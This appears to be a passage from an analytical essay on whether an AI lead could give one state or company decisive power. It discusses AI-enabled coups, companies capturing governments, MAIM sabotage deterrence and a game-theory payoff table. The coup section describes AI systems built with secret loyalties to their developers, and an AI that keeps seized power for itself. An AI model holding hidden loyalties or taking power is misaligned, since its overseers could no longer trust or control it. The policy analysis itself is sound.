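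Software needs no factory, so a lead in AI would affect cyberwarfare first. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first mover's advantage is "significant but perishable". The leader can find and repair flaws in its own software while using similar flaws against others, but only until those others have an AI that does the same. A participant in the discussion of *National security is not international security* accepts that a leader could become unbeatable if, among other things, superintelligence came very soon after AGI and the armed forces adopted it exceptionally fast. The second condition seems harder to meet, because armies buy slowly and have good reasons to test new weapons before relying on them.

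### Taking over a state from inside

Christiano thinks a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war, and that this will take less and less time as technological progress accelerates. He doesn't think a company could gain that kind of lead. Kokotajlo replied that a company might capture its government instead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he imagines it doing so through lobbying and activism, helped by better technology and "maybe some skullduggery".

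The two positions are compatible. If a company captured a major state, it would have the army and territory that Christiano thinks a winner needs. Small groups have often seized large countries, and most military coups involve only a small part of the army. But lobbying normally gives a company influence over a state, which is much less than control. A company that gets the law it wants still depends on officials, judges, soldiers and voters, who may turn against it later.

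Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how AI could remove that dependence. The authors' own summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, a coup fails. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and it describes several ways in which a few people could use such AI to do without the others:

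- Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties, which the systems would keep after a government had put them to use.
- A few senior officials could have exclusive use of the most powerful systems and build up their power before anyone else could respond.

Leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials might attempt an AI-enabled coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes a coup that subverts the existing army from one in which a private group builds its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

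A head of state is much better placed than a company to seize power with AI, because he or she already commands an army and can order it to adopt the technology. A company has to persuade the army to install its systems or build a private force without the government noticing. Even if the army installed systems that were secretly loyal to the company, that loyalty would be useless if officials found it during testing or kept people in charge of the weapons. A coup by a company's leaders is therefore less likely than one by the government that buys its products, though the two could work together.

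Davidson and colleagues propose that developers ban such uses and check their systems for secret loyalties, and that several parties get access to the best models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This last safeguard depends on competition between frontier developers. If only one company had capable enough AI, the government would have no second supplier and no equally capable system to check that company's AI.

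A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup could also fail because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize a country and then hand it over to them, with few people left to keep the AI under control. If the AI's goals differed from theirs, it could keep the power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it doesn't make everyone else much safer.

Governments also have power over companies on their territory. They can cancel contracts, take a company to court, seize its data centres or arrest its managers, and no AI company has an army to resist them. But when the Pentagon used its power against Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, the American military was using the company's model, Claude, to support its operations in Iran, according to Segal. The more a government depends on one developer, the more it harms itself by using its power over that developer.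 A company that wanted to escape control would therefore first try to become indispensable to the government.

### Coalitions and threats of sabotage

Other countries would probably act before a leader became unbeatable. They could trade more with each other and less with the leader, or withhold the machines and materials it needs. Such a coalition could break up if the leader approached members one at a time and offered them access to better AI. The leader's own bloc could split too. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and sensible partners would foresee this. Davidson thinks a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and a government could stop its own regions or companies from breaking away.

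Rivals could also threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state got close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might dominate them or lose control of the AI. They could secretly disrupt its training runs, or physically attack its data centres if that failed. Since every state would expect this, none would openly try to win. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states are likely to make such threats anyway, and that the right measures could turn them into stable deterrence.

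MAIM could prevent a single winner only if rivals noticed the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not a better algorithm running inside it or a model that a company keeps for its own use. A state might therefore notice a real breakthrough too late, or attack a harmless project because of a false alarm.

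The threat also has to be credible. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that kills millions. A cyberattack is less dangerous, but it may cause only a short delay, and the victim may not be able to tell who did it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that this makes such attacks hard to deter with threats of retaliation. States could instead hide and protect their data centres, or reassure rivals by sharing technology or being more open about their work.

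RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to study the same problem. The basic model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has a reason to sabotage the other. These illustrative payoffs show why:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3 each | United States 1, China 4 |
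| **United States sabotages** | United States 4, China 1 | 2 each |

Whatever China does, the United States gets one point more by sabotaging, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage, and each gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. If they expect to play many times, cooperation can last, because a country that sabotages gains one point now and then loses one in every later round. A wonder weapon could destroy that incentive, because a country that expected to win outright would have no later rounds to worry about, and its rival would know this.

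Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarises the case for MAIM as starting from the premise that superintelligence leads to world domination. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a nuclear power that fell behind would have less reason to attack. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, and fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if no such strike were possible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they saw power shifting against them. Bauschard cites a warning that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI. An actor with a very large lead could therefore be in more danger than one with a small lead, at least until it could defend itself.

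Some strategists would rather make winning the race less important. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it wins. Other RAND researchers add that the first to reach advanced AI may not stay ahead. If AI accidents spread through power grids, supply chains or labour markets, a country that lost the race but recovered faster could overtake the winner.
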